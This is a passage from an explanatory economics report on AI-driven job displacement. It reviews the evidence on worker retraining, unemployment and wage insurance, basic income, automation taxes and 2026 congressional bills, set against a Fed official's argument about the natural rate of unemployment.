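If the bookkeeper who lost her job to software qualifies as an electrician, unemployment falls by one person, and one contractor no longer has to bid electricians away from competitors. In the running example, where AI has raised u* to 5.8 percent, moving 850,000 people (0.5 percent of the labor force) from displaced occupations into scarce ones would lower it to 5.3 percent.

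The Fed would still have to keep demand growing, or the newly trained workers could take jobs from other people. Katz, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*, cite an experiment that helped young job seekers in France look for work. Much of the benefit came at the expense of other job seekers where the labor market was weak, but the researchers found no such displacement where it was tight. Training is therefore better suited to Cook's case, in which demand is strong and employers have vacancies, than to a slump.

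Training also lets the government choose whom to help, as Cook pointed out. But officials have to know who needs help and which jobs will be open when the course ends, and they have often been wrong.

### What general training programs have achieved

In his February speech, Barr said that the historical record of meaningful efforts to help workers through such a transition "is not encouraging." He cited *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology* (Katz, 2025), which Lawrence Katz of Harvard wrote for the August 2025 Jackson Hole conference. Katz mainly examines a longer race, in which technology raises the demand for educated workers while schools and colleges raise the supply.

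Education has helped narrow the wage gap before. High school enrollment began rising rapidly around 1910, and educated workers' wage advantage shrank between then and 1950. The advantage grew again after 1980, and Katz attributes about three-quarters of that change in trend to slower growth in the supply of educated workers. So education can change the whole labor market, but it takes decades, and a displaced bookkeeper needs work much sooner.

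The faster option is retraining adults, which the federal government funds mainly through the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA) of 2014. About 70 percent of recent participants had a job within a year of leaving the program, but this is weak evidence of the program's effect because many of them would have found work anyway. A randomized trial avoids this problem by offering the program to applicants chosen by lottery and comparing them with the other applicants.

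The government ran such a trial on the Workforce Investment Act, WIOA's predecessor. *AI labor displacement and the limits of worker retraining* (Jacobs 2025) reports that intensive one-on-one job counseling raised employment and earnings, but that training raised neither in the 30 months after people enrolled. Jacobs calls the evidence inconclusive. Thirty months is a short time to judge a course that keeps people out of work at first, but a 1987–1992 trial of an earlier federal program also found no significant gains in employment or earnings.

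The broadest summary is Anthropic's *Reviewing the evidence on worker retraining programs*, by the independent researcher David Roodman and Anthropic's Maxim Massenkoff. It combines 56 randomized US studies. On average, people offered a training place were two to three percentage points more likely to have a job and earned about $1,000 more a year. The training cost about $13,000 per person, and the government got back more than half of that through higher tax revenue and lower benefit payments. Anthropic would benefit from evidence that retraining works well, because it sells the technology that might displace workers, but the review concluded that existing programs would probably fall short if AI displaced workers at scale.

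### Programs built around employers

The results are much better for sector programs, which train people for a particular industry in partnership with its local employers. Katz and colleagues reviewed four randomized trials covering eight programs and 6,465 participants, most of them low-income adults without a college degree.

| Trial | Main fields | Earnings gain in year 2 | Latest gain measured |
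|---|---|---|---|
| WorkAdvance (four providers) | IT, health care, manufacturing, transportation | 14 percent | 12 percent after about six years |
| Sectoral Employment Impact Study (three providers) | Computer repair, health care, construction, manufacturing | 29 percent | No later figure |
| Year Up | IT, business and finance | 39 percent | 34 percent in year 5 |
| Project Quest | Health care | Slightly negative, as most were still studying | 15 percent in year 11 |

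The best of these programs pay for themselves. Per Scholas, a New York provider that took part in two of the trials, cost about $4,500 more per person than the services the comparison group used, and its WorkAdvance participants earned an extra $28,700 over five years. Year Up, which gives young adults six months of classes and a six-month internship, cost about $23,000 per person and produced benefits worth 1.66 times that amount within five years.

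These programs did less to raise employment. WorkAdvance participants were 5.3 percentage points more likely to have a job after two years, but the advantage was gone by the fifth or sixth year. Year Up's effect on employment faded in the third year. Most of the lasting gain in earnings came from higher hourly pay, because the programs moved people into better jobs.

This makes the results less impressive for the Fed than they look. A program that turns a cashier into an IT technician raises her pay without necessarily reducing unemployment. It could still lower u* if she fills a job that had been hard to fill and her old job goes to somebody with fewer options. The trials did not measure this effect on other people.

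#### Why the link to employers matters

Katz and colleagues suggest that employers provide too little training in skills that other firms can use. A hospital that pays to train a technician may lose her to another hospital, so local hospitals together train fewer technicians than they need. An outside program can provide the missing training because it meets its goal whichever hospital hires her.

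Program staff who talk to employers regularly can also notice when demand for skills changes. Per Scholas taught computer repair and refurbishing in the early 2000s, then moved to a wider range of IT skills, and produced large gains with both. The gains lasted, which fits better with a persistent shortage of training than with good timing alone, because gains from timing should have faded as other workers learned the same skills.

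A third possibility is that the programs succeed because they vouch for people whom employers would otherwise overlook. Some evidence on this comes from two WorkAdvance providers that at first placed many participants directly in jobs and later trained more of them before placing them. Katz and colleagues compared the two periods and concluded that the training itself seemed crucial, though they call the evidence suggestive.

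The federal system, by contrast, gives people with WIOA vouchers a choice of more than 75,000 programs but no comparable figures on how well they perform (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026, *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*). Less than 10 percent of WIOA training in 2023–24 involved paid on-the-job training, and only 2 percent involved apprenticeships. Jacobs and Canedy also cite an estimate that about 40 percent of participants end up in support roles such as nursing assistant, where demand is high but pay is low.

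The sector model would be hard to adopt everywhere. Its providers screen applicants for motivation and basic skills, and some require a drug test or a high school diploma. The lotteries took place after this screening, so the gains are real for people who passed but may not extend to those who didn't. Attempts to copy the leading programs have often failed, according to Anthropic. Even within WorkAdvance, one of the four providers had little effect on earnings. Building relationships with employers and learning to track local demand for skills can take years, according to the newsletter Work Shift's summary of the same review.

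### Retraining after job losses from trade

Most people in these trials were poor or young, while AI may displace experienced, well-paid workers. The closest precedent is Trade Adjustment Assistance, which Congress created in 1962 to provide training and income support to people who lost their jobs to imports. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) describes two evaluations of the program that reached opposite conclusions.

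A 2012 evaluation for the Labor Department compared participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance program with similar unemployed workers over four years. By the end, participants had almost caught up in employment and earnings, but they had not made up for the time spent in training. The evaluation estimated a net cost to society of $53,802 per participant. The period included the Great Recession, when newly trained workers had few openings to apply for.

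Benjamin Hyman's 2018 study used a better comparison. Some Labor Department investigators approved far more applications than others handling the same industry, so whether a group of workers got help depended partly on which investigator handled their case. Hyman used these differences to study 20 years of Census Bureau data on displaced workers. Those who retrained gave up about $10,000 in income during the course but earned $50,000 more over ten years. They were also more likely to change industry and move to places with better opportunities, the kind of adjustment that lowers u*. The gains faded over time only in states where training was short.

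Hyman's result is the more convincing of the two because the choice of investigator had little to do with how capable or motivated the workers were. It also covers ten years rather than four, long enough for the benefits of training to appear. It is the best evidence that retraining can help people who lose established jobs.

But the program reached few of those people. Increased trade with China may have eliminated as many as 2 million jobs in the early to mid-2000s, yet from 2004 to 2006 the program covered about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year entered training. Workers had to show that trade had caused their job loss, and many waited months or years for help. Proving that AI caused a layoff would probably be harder, since a firm can adopt AI, lose customers and reorganize in the same year. Congress let the program lapse in 2022, so workers newly laid off because of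 trade or AI cannot use it.

### How workers exposed to AI have fared

*How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) examines whether training helps people in the occupations most exposed to AI. It uses federal records from 2012 to 2023 to match people in about 108,000 periods of training with similar people who had received only help with their job search. After training, workers from highly exposed occupations, such as customer service representatives and office clerks, earned about $1,470 more per quarter than their matches. That gain was roughly 25 percent smaller than the gain for workers from less exposed occupations.

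Gains also depended on what people trained for. Those who aimed for another AI-intensive occupation gained about $1,040 a quarter, 29 percent less than exposed workers as a whole. In a revised version with data through 2024, Hyman and colleagues found that the gain for exposed workers had risen from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. They attribute the increase mainly to moves into occupations less exposed to AI, which may be the best response for many people.

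The estimated gains are probably too high. A gain of $1,470 a quarter is nearly $5,900 a year, about six times the average in randomized trials. Matching can account for age, schooling and previous occupation, but not for determination, and determined people may be more likely to sign up for a course. The main sample also includes only people who had earnings in every quarter studied, though dropping that requirement barely changed the result. The records cover only three quarters after the program.

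The gains were largest when the labor market was tightest, perhaps because employers were more willing to risk hiring someone with a new certificate. This matters for Cook's argument because training might work well if AI raised unemployment while vacancies stayed plentiful, but the same course could achieve much less in a slump. However, an earlier review of more than 200 evaluations suggested that programs for the unemployed work better in weak labor markets, so economists have not settled the question.

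Jacobs and Canedy were more pessimistic in May 2026. They studied about 23 million completed periods of WIOA participation and scored each by the change in the person's wages and in how routine their work was. The typical score showed little change. After the program, 45 percent of participants returned to their old industry and 27 percent to their old occupation. Apprenticeships and other employer-led programs had the best results.

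The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Only about 5 percent of Jacobs and Canedy's participants received any training, while everyone in Hyman and colleagues' main group did. Jacobs and Canedy also measured exposure to older kinds of automation, so a move that counts as a success in their index could leave a worker more exposed to AI. Their main finding is that the federal system rarely gets people out of a declining line of work, which is a serious weakness if it is to reduce a mismatch between workers and jobs.

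### Could training reach enough people in time?

The government spends about $500 million a year on WIOA's 200,000 training vouchers, compared with $25 billion on Pell Grants for college students. The vouchers average $2,500 each, about a fifth of what training cost in the randomized trials.

In the running example, AI leaves about 2.5 million more people out of work even after the Fed has dealt with the slack. Training them all would take more than 12 years at the present rate. Doing it in one year at $13,000 each would cost about $33 billion, 65 times what the vouchers cost now. In the trials, training raised employment by two to three percentage points on average. The same effect here would put 50,000 to 75,000 of these people in work, lowering the unemployment rate by about 0.04 percentage points, compared with the 1.5 points that AI added. Anthropic's review doesn't include this calculation,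 but it also concluded that the effects of training "would not leave a dent in a persistently high unemployment rate," according to Work Shift.

The true effect could be larger. Many people in the trials found work without the training, which limited how much it could raise employment. If AI had eliminated their occupations, fewer would have found work on their own, and training could have made more difference. But even if training raised trainees' employment rate by 20 percentage points, eight times the average effect, it would lower unemployment by only 0.3 points.

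Not everyone in an exposed occupation would need help. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* puts 34.7 million workers in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI, but rates 23.9 million of them as better placed than most to change jobs. It identifies 3.3 million who are highly exposed and poorly placed to adapt. Retraining could sensibly start with them, though they outnumber a year's vouchers by more than 16 to 1. Per Scholas has trained a little more than 30,000 people in its history, according to America Forward's *Responding to a Rapidly-Changing Economy*.

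Retraining is also slow. The courses in Anthropic's review lasted six months on average, and Project Quest's took one to three years. Work Shift notes that the leading programs were not designed for skilled professionals, who may need years of retraining to recover their old incomes. A 50-year-old accountant might reasonably decide that a three-year nursing degree isn't worth it. The FOMC can cut rates at its next meeting, though a cut also takes time to create jobs.

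AI may also change the job a course prepares people for before the course ends. Year Up and Per Scholas got their results by preparing people for entry-level work in IT and business, which is among the work AI now does best. The trials enrolled people before ChatGPT existed, so their results may overstate what the same courses would achieve today. Jacobs warns that workers have often retrained from one occupation vulnerable to automation into another.

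AI also threatens some of the jobs people use to move up. In testimony to a Senate committee, Heck discussed these "gateway" jobs, which can lead to better-paid work without a four-year degree. Five of the ten largest occupations with high exposure to AI are gateway jobs, and official projections show demand falling for all five. Where such jobs survive, AI may take over the tasks people used to learn from.

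Two of Barr's points give more reason for hope. He noted that AI might help displaced workers learn new skills, which could shorten courses. He also cited a New York Fed survey in which far more firms using AI planned to retrain their staff than had cut hiring or jobs. An employer that retrains its own staff knows which job it is training them for, which avoids the hardest problem in retraining. But this doesn't help graduates whom firms never hired.

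### What governments did in 2026

Federal policy moved slowly. Congress had not renewed WIOA, and panelists quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *How to Prepare Workers for Artificial Intelligence Disruption as Safety Nets Erode* said federal support for retraining was shrinking. At a Senate hearing, one senator described a bill to bring educators, employers and other local groups together in regional partnerships offering apprenticeships, credentials and training in the use of AI, according to a transcript by Rev. These partnerships follow the approach with the best evidence behind it. The same senator was working with three others on the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, which would have the Labor Department collect data on how AI affects jobs. The data could help officials decide what to train people for, though the bill would not provide training itself.

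Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) reports that emerging state policies include a "right to retraining" and that politicians of both parties support a large expansion of funded apprenticeships. It describes the national debate as "a soup, not a plan" and warns against treating training as a cure-all.

RAISE US, a nonpartisan organization that Indiana's former Republican governor Eric Holcomb co-chairs, has also raised more than $500 million in private money to prepare for AI's effects on work, about as much as the government spends on training vouchers in a year. In an August paper on helping young people start their careers, Rachel Lipson, one of the organization's advisers, pointed to France, where large subsidies and new industry councils helped more than double the number of apprentices, to 1 million, in five years. Growth at that pace would be fast enough to matter if AI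 displaced workers gradually.

Lipson also warned that training cannot make up for a fall in entry-level hiring. The young people who account for the gap in the Stanford payroll data may already have the skills that employers used to want. If firms need fewer beginners, an extra certificate will help one applicant compete against others but won't increase the number of jobs.

Anthropic's review recommended rapidly expanding one leading program for a specific group of workers and measuring the results. Late 2026 is a good time to try this, because unemployment is low and people who finish a course have jobs to apply for. If governments wait until AI has raised unemployment, they will be building the programs while the people who need them are already out of work.

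## What other policies have been proposed for workers whom AI displaces?

The main proposals besides training are stronger unemployment insurance, wage insurance, a basic income and taxes on automation. Unemployment benefits and a basic income would protect people's incomes but do little about the mismatch between workers and jobs, which is the problem in Cook's scenario. Wage insurance might reduce unemployment somewhat by getting people back to work sooner. An automation tax would slow displacement, but also the productivity growth that comes with it.

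Most people who proposed these policies in 2026 were responding to the prospect of AI layoffs, not to Cook. Chen, an exception, cites Cook's speech before listing policies that could do what rate cuts cannot.

### Stronger unemployment insurance

Unemployment insurance replaces part of a laid-off worker's pay for a limited time. States run it within federal rules. Most pay for up to 26 weeks, but Florida, Kentucky and North Carolina stop at 12, according to Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, which does not cite Cook. Florida and Arizona replace less than 15 percent of average weekly wages.

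Benefits do the most to reduce unemployment when spending is weak. They help people who have lost their jobs keep paying rent and buying groceries, which protects other people's jobs. NELP, a worker advocacy group, puts the effect at nearly two dollars of local economic activity for every dollar of benefits in *A Vetted Solution to Potential AI Job Loss*.

In Cook's case there is no slack, so the extra spending from benefits would mostly raise prices, as it would after a rate cut. But paying $500 a week for a year to the 2.5 million additional people out of work in the running example would cost only $65 billion, or about 0.2 percent of US output. The Fed could offset that spending with a slightly higher policy rate, so inflation is a weak reason to deny them benefits.

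Generous benefits could also raise the natural rate of unemployment (u*) if people searched less hard for work. Equitable Growth cites California data from 2000 to 2020 that show little sign of this. It also points out that benefits give people time to find a job that suits their skills. After North Carolina cut benefits in 2013, it notes, job matches and wages there got worse. But more time to search won't teach the bookkeeper an electrician's skills. Equitable Growth concludes that the system can handle temporary downturns but not a restructuring of the labor market.

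Unemployment insurance also misses many of the people AI seems to affect most. Applicants generally need about a year of earnings history, so graduates who have never found a job usually get nothing. In 2022, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that almost 75 percent of unemployed people who might have been eligible did not apply. Benefits don't replace health insurance either. An opinion article in the Miami Herald calls this the main obstacle to long-term support, because people who keep their former employer's plan have to pay the employer's share as well as their own.

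Senator Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, wants to raise the minimum standards for unemployment benefits. The draft text of the U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026) would require every state to pay benefits for at least 26 weeks. Workers would get at least 75 percent of their previous weekly pay, up to a maximum set by the state. That maximum could be no lower than two-thirds of the state's average weekly wage. If the bookkeeper earned $1,000 a week in a state where the average is $1,200, she would receive at least $750, since the state's maximum could be no lower than $800.

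*Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) describes a bill that would let benefits last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5 percent. That threshold suits a deep recession better than Cook's scenario. National unemployment peaks at 6.3 percent in the running example, so the bookkeeper would get the full 52 weeks only if her state's rate were much higher.

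Another part of the bill, called Transition Wages, fits her situation better. It would give people who lose their jobs to technological change up to 26 more weeks of support while they retrain. But officials would have to decide which workers had lost their jobs to technology, which could cause the same delays as the test for job losses from trade. The bill would also create a jobseeker's allowance for people outside the regular system, including gig workers.

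### Wage insurance

Wage insurance pays people who take a new job at lower pay than their old one. The payments start only when they return to work, which gives them a reason to do so quickly.

The United States has tried wage insurance on a small scale, as part of Trade Adjustment Assistance. Workers aged 50 and over whose new job paid no more than $50,000 a year could claim half the difference between their old and new pay, up to $10,000 over two years. An eligible bookkeeper who went from earning $60,000 to an office job at $44,000 would get $8,000 a year, or $16,000 over two years, without the limit. The limit would cut her total to $10,000.

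Benjamin Hyman, who found large gains from the same program's training, studied its wage insurance with Brian Kovak and Adam Leive. They compared workers on either side of the age limit, who were otherwise similar. Workers who qualified were more likely to have a job in the short run and earned more in total over the longer run, mainly because they spent less time out of work. The researchers also concluded that the benefit paid for itself.

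If wage insurance cut displaced workers' time unemployed by a tenth, the 1.5-point rise in u* in the running example would shrink by about 0.15 points. That figure is hypothetical, but it is larger than the 0.04-point reduction from training everyone at the average success rate. Wage insurance would add little to inflation, because people who found work sooner would add to output as well as to spending.

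The evidence on wage insurance comes from older workers who had lost their jobs to trade, and it may not apply to AI. Wage insurance works only if there are lower-paid jobs that displaced people can do. If AI eliminated most clerical work at once, helping one bookkeeper return to work faster might just make another wait longer. The insurance also doesn't help graduates who have no previous wage to insure.

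### A basic income or a public job

A basic income gives everyone the same payment, whether or not they work. It would reach gig workers and graduates who haven't found jobs, without anyone having to prove that AI was to blame.

A basic income would also be expensive. Paying $1,000 a month to roughly 275 million people aged 16 and over would cost $3.3 trillion a year, about 11 percent of US output and 50 times the cost of the unemployment benefits in the earlier example. If the government borrowed the money, spending would surge, and in an economy without slack the extra spending would mostly raise prices. If it taxed the rich instead, demand would rise less because they would spend less. Either way, a basic income would not match workers to vacancies, and some people might choose to work less. Cook's preference for targeted policies is a good argument against it unless displacement becomes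 very widespread.

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, would rather have the government create jobs. In The American Prospect's *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026), which does not mention Cook, he argues that most Americans want to work and that there is plenty for them to do, such as caring for older people and repairing infrastructure. His model is the Works Progress Administration, which employed millions during the Great Depression. He also supports retraining, but says it could be inadequate on its own during mass unemployment.

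A jobs program reduces unemployment directly, even when private employers have no use for the workers' skills. Its effect on inflation would depend on the kind of work. Employing former bookkeepers as classroom assistants would add little to the demand for scarce workers, while a large building program would compete with data centers for electricians.

### The case for taxing automation

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* that firms will automate more than is good even for the firms themselves. The paper does not cite Cook, and it focuses on weak spending, as in the demand models discussed earlier.

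It describes an industry of N identical firms, each of which chooses what share of its tasks to give to AI. Automating a task saves a firm s in costs. It also reduces customer spending in the industry by ℓ, because the worker who did the task now has less to spend. The firms split the industry's sales equally, so the one that automates bears only ℓ/N of that loss. Each further task is harder to automate, and k measures how fast this extra cost rises. A firm stops when one more task would bring no gain, which gives:

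share of tasks automated = (s − ℓ/N) / k

Suppose a worker costs 20 per task and AI costs 10, so the saving, s, is 10. Displaced workers recover a fifth of their lost pay through new jobs or benefits, and would have spent half of the rest on the industry's products. The industry therefore loses 0.5 × 0.8 × 20, or 8, in spending per automated task, which is ℓ. With four firms and k at 20, each firm automates (10 − 8/4)/20, or 40 percent, of its tasks.

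If the firms made the decision jointly, they would take the whole loss of 8 into account and automate only (10 − 8)/20, or 10 percent, of tasks. Compared with no automation, each firm's profit per task is 0.1 higher if all four automate 10 percent and 0.8 lower if all four automate 40 percent. But if one firm automated 40 percent while its rivals stayed at 10, its profit per task would be 1.0 higher than with no automation. An agreement to stop at 10 percent would therefore collapse, even though every firm could foresee the lower profits.

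A tax of 6 per automated task solves this problem. The tax equals the sales that the other three firms lose when one firm automates a task, ℓ × (1 − 1/N), and it lowers the share of tasks each firm automates to (10 − 6 − 2)/20, or 10 percent. The table compares the tax with other policies in the same example.

| Policy | Share firms automate | Share that maximizes joint profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 percent | 10 percent |
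| Basic income | 40 percent | 10 percent |
| Tax on profits | 40 percent | 10 percent |
| Displaced workers recover 60 percent of lost pay instead of 20 percent | 45 percent | 30 percent |
| Tax of 6 per automated task | 10 percent | 10 percent |

A basic income supports living standards but leaves the rate of automation unchanged. It adds the same amount to spending however many tasks a firm automates, so it doesn't affect what the firm gains by automating another. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas limit this finding to unconditional payments, not every kind of basic income. A tax on profits doesn't slow automation either, because a firm that keeps 70 percent of its profit still wants that profit to be as large as possible.

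Better unemployment benefits, wage insurance and retraining reduce the problem by replacing more of the income that displaced workers lose. In the example, firms then automate slightly more because they lose fewer sales, but the automated share that would maximize their joint profit rises much more. The gap between the two falls from 30 percentage points to 15, and the tax needed to close it falls from 6 to 3.

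This argument for a tax is much weaker in Cook's case. It depends on the lost spending not being replaced, and the basic model assumes that firms' owners spend none of their gains in the industry. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax that assumption and find a smaller gap. Their model has no central bank, which could cut rates to replace the lost spending. If demand is already strong, as Cook supposed, there may be little to replace. And if displaced workers moved into better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little, and the best policy in the model would be a subsidy.

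Another argument for the tax fits Cook's case better. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite research by Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi, who found that firms automate too much when displaced workers can't borrow while they change careers. Slower automation would spread the job losses over more years, so fewer people would be looking for a new occupation at once and u* would rise less. The tax could also be temporary. João Guerreiro and colleagues found that the best tax on robots falls to zero as displaced workers retire and younger ones choose other careers.

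### Objections to an automation tax

A tax that slows automation also slows productivity growth, which would make Cook's tradeoff worse. In the earlier example of a productivity boom, cutting productivity growth from 3 to 2 percent a year would raise the growth of unit labor costs from 0.5 to 1.5 percent. Casar intends his tax partly to slow adoption, since that would give workers more time to adapt. This is reasonable if AI displaces people faster than they can change jobs, but if they can keep up, the tax would reduce income for little benefit.

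Automation is also hard to define. If a firm buys accounting software and doesn't replace its bookkeeper when she retires, it has arguably automated her job, but a new firm that uses the same software and never employed a bookkeeper would have nothing to report. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats how to define taxable AI companies and activities as a persistent question. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think tax authorities could estimate automation from payroll records, purchasing records and mandatory reports, and that even an imprecise tax would help.

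Casar would avoid the question by taxing the use of AI. AI providers would pay the tax based on the number of tokens (the units of text they already count for billing) and the computing power behind them. The rate would be higher for heavy use by large corporations. AI use is easier to measure, but taxing it is less well targeted, because a tool that helps a nurse could be taxed as much as one that replaces a clerk.

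Firms could also move the work abroad. A US company might send its bookkeeping to a foreign firm that uses untaxed AI, and the bookkeeper would lose her job anyway. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest agreements between countries or a charge at the border, like those used in climate policy. On the related worry about competition with China, Casar says he doesn't want a race that leaves workers in both countries worse off. This answer explains his priorities but wouldn't stop firms from moving work abroad.

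#### Subsidizing jobs instead

The government could also make workers cheaper to employ. Casar notes that the tax system favors automation, because firms pay payroll tax on wages but not on AI. Fornaro and Wolf recommend employment subsidies or cuts in labor taxes, which would lower firms' costs and inflation while supporting workers' incomes and spending. A rate cut can support spending too, but it doesn't lower the cost of labor.

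In the first year of their example, prices have to rise by about 2.2 percent before firms will employ everyone. A wage subsidy of roughly the same percentage would make that increase unnecessary. It would cost about 1.3 percent of output, or nearly $400 billion a year for an economy the size of the United States, and would have to grow as AI took over more tasks. Of the policies discussed here, the subsidy best addresses their version of the tradeoff, in which workers are interchangeable. It would help less in Cook's version, because making a bookkeeper cheaper to hire doesn't give them the skills to work as an electrician.

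### A policy list that builds on Cook

Chen proposes policies in four areas:

- **Taxes and transfers:** a tax on the computing power that AI uses, longer and larger unemployment benefits, and a public fund that would own a share of AI infrastructure and pay dividends to households.
- **Work:** a shorter working week, retraining, and tax credits for firms that keep or add staff.
- **Finance:** bank stress tests that include AI-related losses, and closer monitoring of private lenders and the insurers that invest with them.
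- **AI itself:** safety evaluations before release, possible licensing of large training runs, and a slower rollout in fields where rapid job losses could be dangerous.

Some proposals fit Cook's scenario poorly. A shorter work week, for example, would spread bookkeeping work among more people, but it would worsen the shortage of electricians if it applied to them too.

Chen's most useful point is that existing unemployment insurance responds within about six months, much faster than a new program of transfers. In simulations of rapid AI adoption, transfers worth about 10 percent of national income that arrive after six months keep labor's share of income above 40 percent, compared with 56 percent at the start. With smaller transfers that arrive after more than two years, labor's share collapses. The model probably exaggerates the danger, and the larger transfers would cost nearly as much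 as the basic income above. But the advantage of having a program ready doesn't depend on the model. Equitable Growth notes that Congress has had to pass temporary extensions of unemployment benefits nine times.

### Bills before Congress

By October 2026, members of Congress had introduced a series of bills on AI and jobs, many of which would create training programs, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*. Senate Democrats made the largest proposals for income support and taxes.

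| Proposal | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act (Wyden) | Raise and extend unemployment benefits, pay people while they retrain, and create a jobseeker's allowance | Draft released October 23, 2026 |
| Data center tax package (Wyden) | Tax data center operators and end several of their tax breaks | Discussion draft released October 23, 2026 |
| Make AI Work for Americans Act (Kelly) | Set up a trust fund for workers, paid for by the AI industry | Introduced in September 2026 |

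The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) describes Wyden's unemployment bill as draft legislation, and the published text has no bill number, although news reports said the bill had been introduced. Its three co-sponsors are Democrats, including Chuck Schumer, the party's leader in the Senate. Blake thinks the bill is unlikely to get through the Republican-controlled committee.

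Wyden's data center tax would help pay for assistance to workers. It would also reduce demand for the chips, electricity and construction workers whose rising cost worried Cook in the fall of 2026. Unlike a rate increase, a tax could slow data center construction without making mortgages more expensive. But less computing power now could mean smaller productivity gains later, and some operators might build abroad.

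Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona has a broader plan. His *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026) says the plan would require the companies that benefit most from AI to invest in workers. Supporters quoted in his *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) say the money would go into an AI Horizon Fund and pay for training, paid work that leads to a credential, and a stronger safety net. These supporters include Gina Raimondo, a former commerce secretary who now runs RAISE US.

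Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) reported in July that a Republican and a Democratic senator were pushing together for better data. Data alone would not provide income to displaced workers, but it could help officials set the thresholds and eligibility rules that the other proposals need.

The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. Wyden's draft would give states until January 1, 2028, to adopt its minimum benefits, so even quick passage might not help people who lose their jobs in 2027.
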